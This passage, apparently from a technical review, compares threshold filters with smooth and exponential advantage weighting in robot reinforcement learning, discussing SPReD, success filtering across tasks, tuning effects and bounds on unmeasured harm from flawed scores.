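A filter at zero advantage makes most of its mistakes on actions that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Grigsby and Qi found that advantage estimates cluster near zero, where randomness in the critic can move an action across the threshold. If true advantages are normally distributed and the critic's errors have half their standard deviation, the filter misclassifies about 15% of actions. If the two standard deviations are equal, it misclassifies 25%.

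Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replaced a hard cutoff with smooth weights in a method called SPReD. Their robots learn mainly by practice but also imitate a few demonstrations. An earlier method, the Q-filter, imitates a demonstrated action only if the critic scores it higher than the policy's own action. SPReD uses several critics and gives each demonstrated action a weight between 0 and 1.

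One version sets the weight to the probability that the demonstrated action is better. The other uses

weight = exp(A/b) − 1, limited to between 0 and 1,

where b grows with the spread of the critics' estimates. This exponential version still gives no weight to demonstrations that appear worse than the policy. Above that point, the weight rises smoothly from zero and reaches 1 when the advantage is about 0.69b. It is therefore a mixture of a threshold filter and exponential weighting, and its success wouldn't show that inferior demonstrations deserve some weight.

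Zhu and colleagues also prove that smooth weights give less variable training updates than a binary filter. If a demonstration has a 50% chance of being better, a filter that relies on one noisy estimate will sometimes give it a weight of 1 and sometimes 0, while SPReD always gives it 0.5. The average influence is the same, but the filter adds random variation. This reasoning assumes that the filter accepts each demonstration at random, with a probability equal to its smooth weight. A filter that accepted every demonstration would add no such variation, so smooth weights don't have this advantage over every possible filter.

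In experiments on eight robotics tasks, SPReD's largest gain was in block stacking, where it reached 92.0% success and an existing method reached 6.4% after the same amount of practice. The gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of smooth weighting, because SPReD also estimates values with several critics, while the Q-filter uses one.

### Filtering by success across many tasks

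A robot can also filter without a critic by keeping only its successful attempts. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares training on these successes with two methods that use a critic. The experiments use policies that can already attempt many tasks. In each round, the robot attempts every training task several times, pools the experience and updates its policy. One critic method leaves the policy unchanged and chooses the action the critic rates highest from several the policy proposes. The other trains the policy to favour actions the critic rates highly.

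When the training tasks were varied enough, all three methods improved performance on some new tasks. Both critic-based methods generalised substantially better than filtering by success, and training towards high ratings did best. As the number of training tasks grew, the critic-based methods also avoided the forgetting that affected filtering.

This main comparison is evidence more about the score than about the shape of the weights. Filtering by success treats clumsy and smooth successes alike, and it discards every good step in a failed attempt. Like ranking a whole dataset at once, it can also skew the data towards easy tasks. If a robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts at an easy task and 5% at a hard one, the easy task supplies 16 times as many successes from the same number of attempts. Exponential weights based only on success would have the same problems, because they would also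 give all successes one weight and all failures another.

### Why the results differ

The data left after selection predicts these results better than the size of the full dataset. Filtering did well on the near-expert demonstrations even though they contained only 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, compared with a million in each play dataset. A zero threshold probably kept about half of the near-expert steps, and most of them were good. In humanoid running and in the maze, the filter removed most of the data or the links between its parts.

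Such losses do more harm on harder tasks. A humanoid with dozens of joints needs examples of many different postures, including awkward ones it must recover from. If the only examples of a recovery have below-average estimated advantages, a filter removes all of them. Cartpole has few enough possible situations that a small set of good actions can cover them.

Noise in the scores can favour either rule. Small errors near zero hurt a threshold filter most, especially where the affected steps connect parts of a task. Raw exponential weights are most vulnerable to large errors, because one overrated action can dominate a batch. Rescaling the advantages or capping the weights removes much of this risk, so results for uncapped raw weights are weak evidence of how a carefully built version would perform.

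The results also depend on tuning. Researchers usually try several temperatures for exponential weighting but only one cutoff for the filter. This favours exponential weighting when the range of temperatures is wide, and the filter when the range is narrow or the advantages are badly scaled. A filter with a fixed threshold also depends on what each action is compared with. In CRR, using the best sampled action instead of the average one lowered the humanoid running score from 412 to 226. None of these studies matched the two rules on KL divergence, effective sample size or largest probability ratio, so some of the differences in results may come from how strongly each rule selected.

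### Task success and unmeasured costs

These comparisons measure task success or the rewards a simulated robot earns. A policy can score well on either while behaving in ways the score doesn't measure. Carey's experiments, described earlier, measured performance separately from a flawed score, but they compared a filter with plain imitation and full optimisation, not with exponential weighting.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence about a quality the score does not capture. They reviewed 70 successful human demonstrations of inserting a tube and marked every step that showed hesitation, a detour or a jerky movement. They checked whether the critic, trained only on task success, assigned those steps advantages below the median for their demonstration.

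| Problem | Marked steps in the lower half |
|---|---|
| Hesitation | 71.3% |
| Detour | 64.0% |
| Jerky movement | 50.7% |

Keeping only the half of the steps that the critic scores highest would make hesitation about 43% less common and detours about 28% less common, but jerky movements would stay as common as before. If jerkiness damaged the equipment, filtering with this critic wouldn't change the amount of damage. This case is mild because the unmeasured harm is unrelated to the score. The experiments don't test the more dangerous case, where the highest-scoring behaviour is also the most harmful.

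Most of these studies also used threshold filters, which lack the quantilizer's guarantee because they don't fix q in advance. Only the top-half filter in *AWLS* fixed its fraction, so the ratio for any demonstration is at most 2.

The exponential weights in the same experiment were also limited, to between 1 and about 20, so no action could become more than about 20 times as common in the reweighted data. If the advantages were roughly normally distributed, an action would typically become at most about 4 times as common. The two rules therefore had similar success rates, but the filter's worst-case limit on unmeasured harm was a tenth as large.
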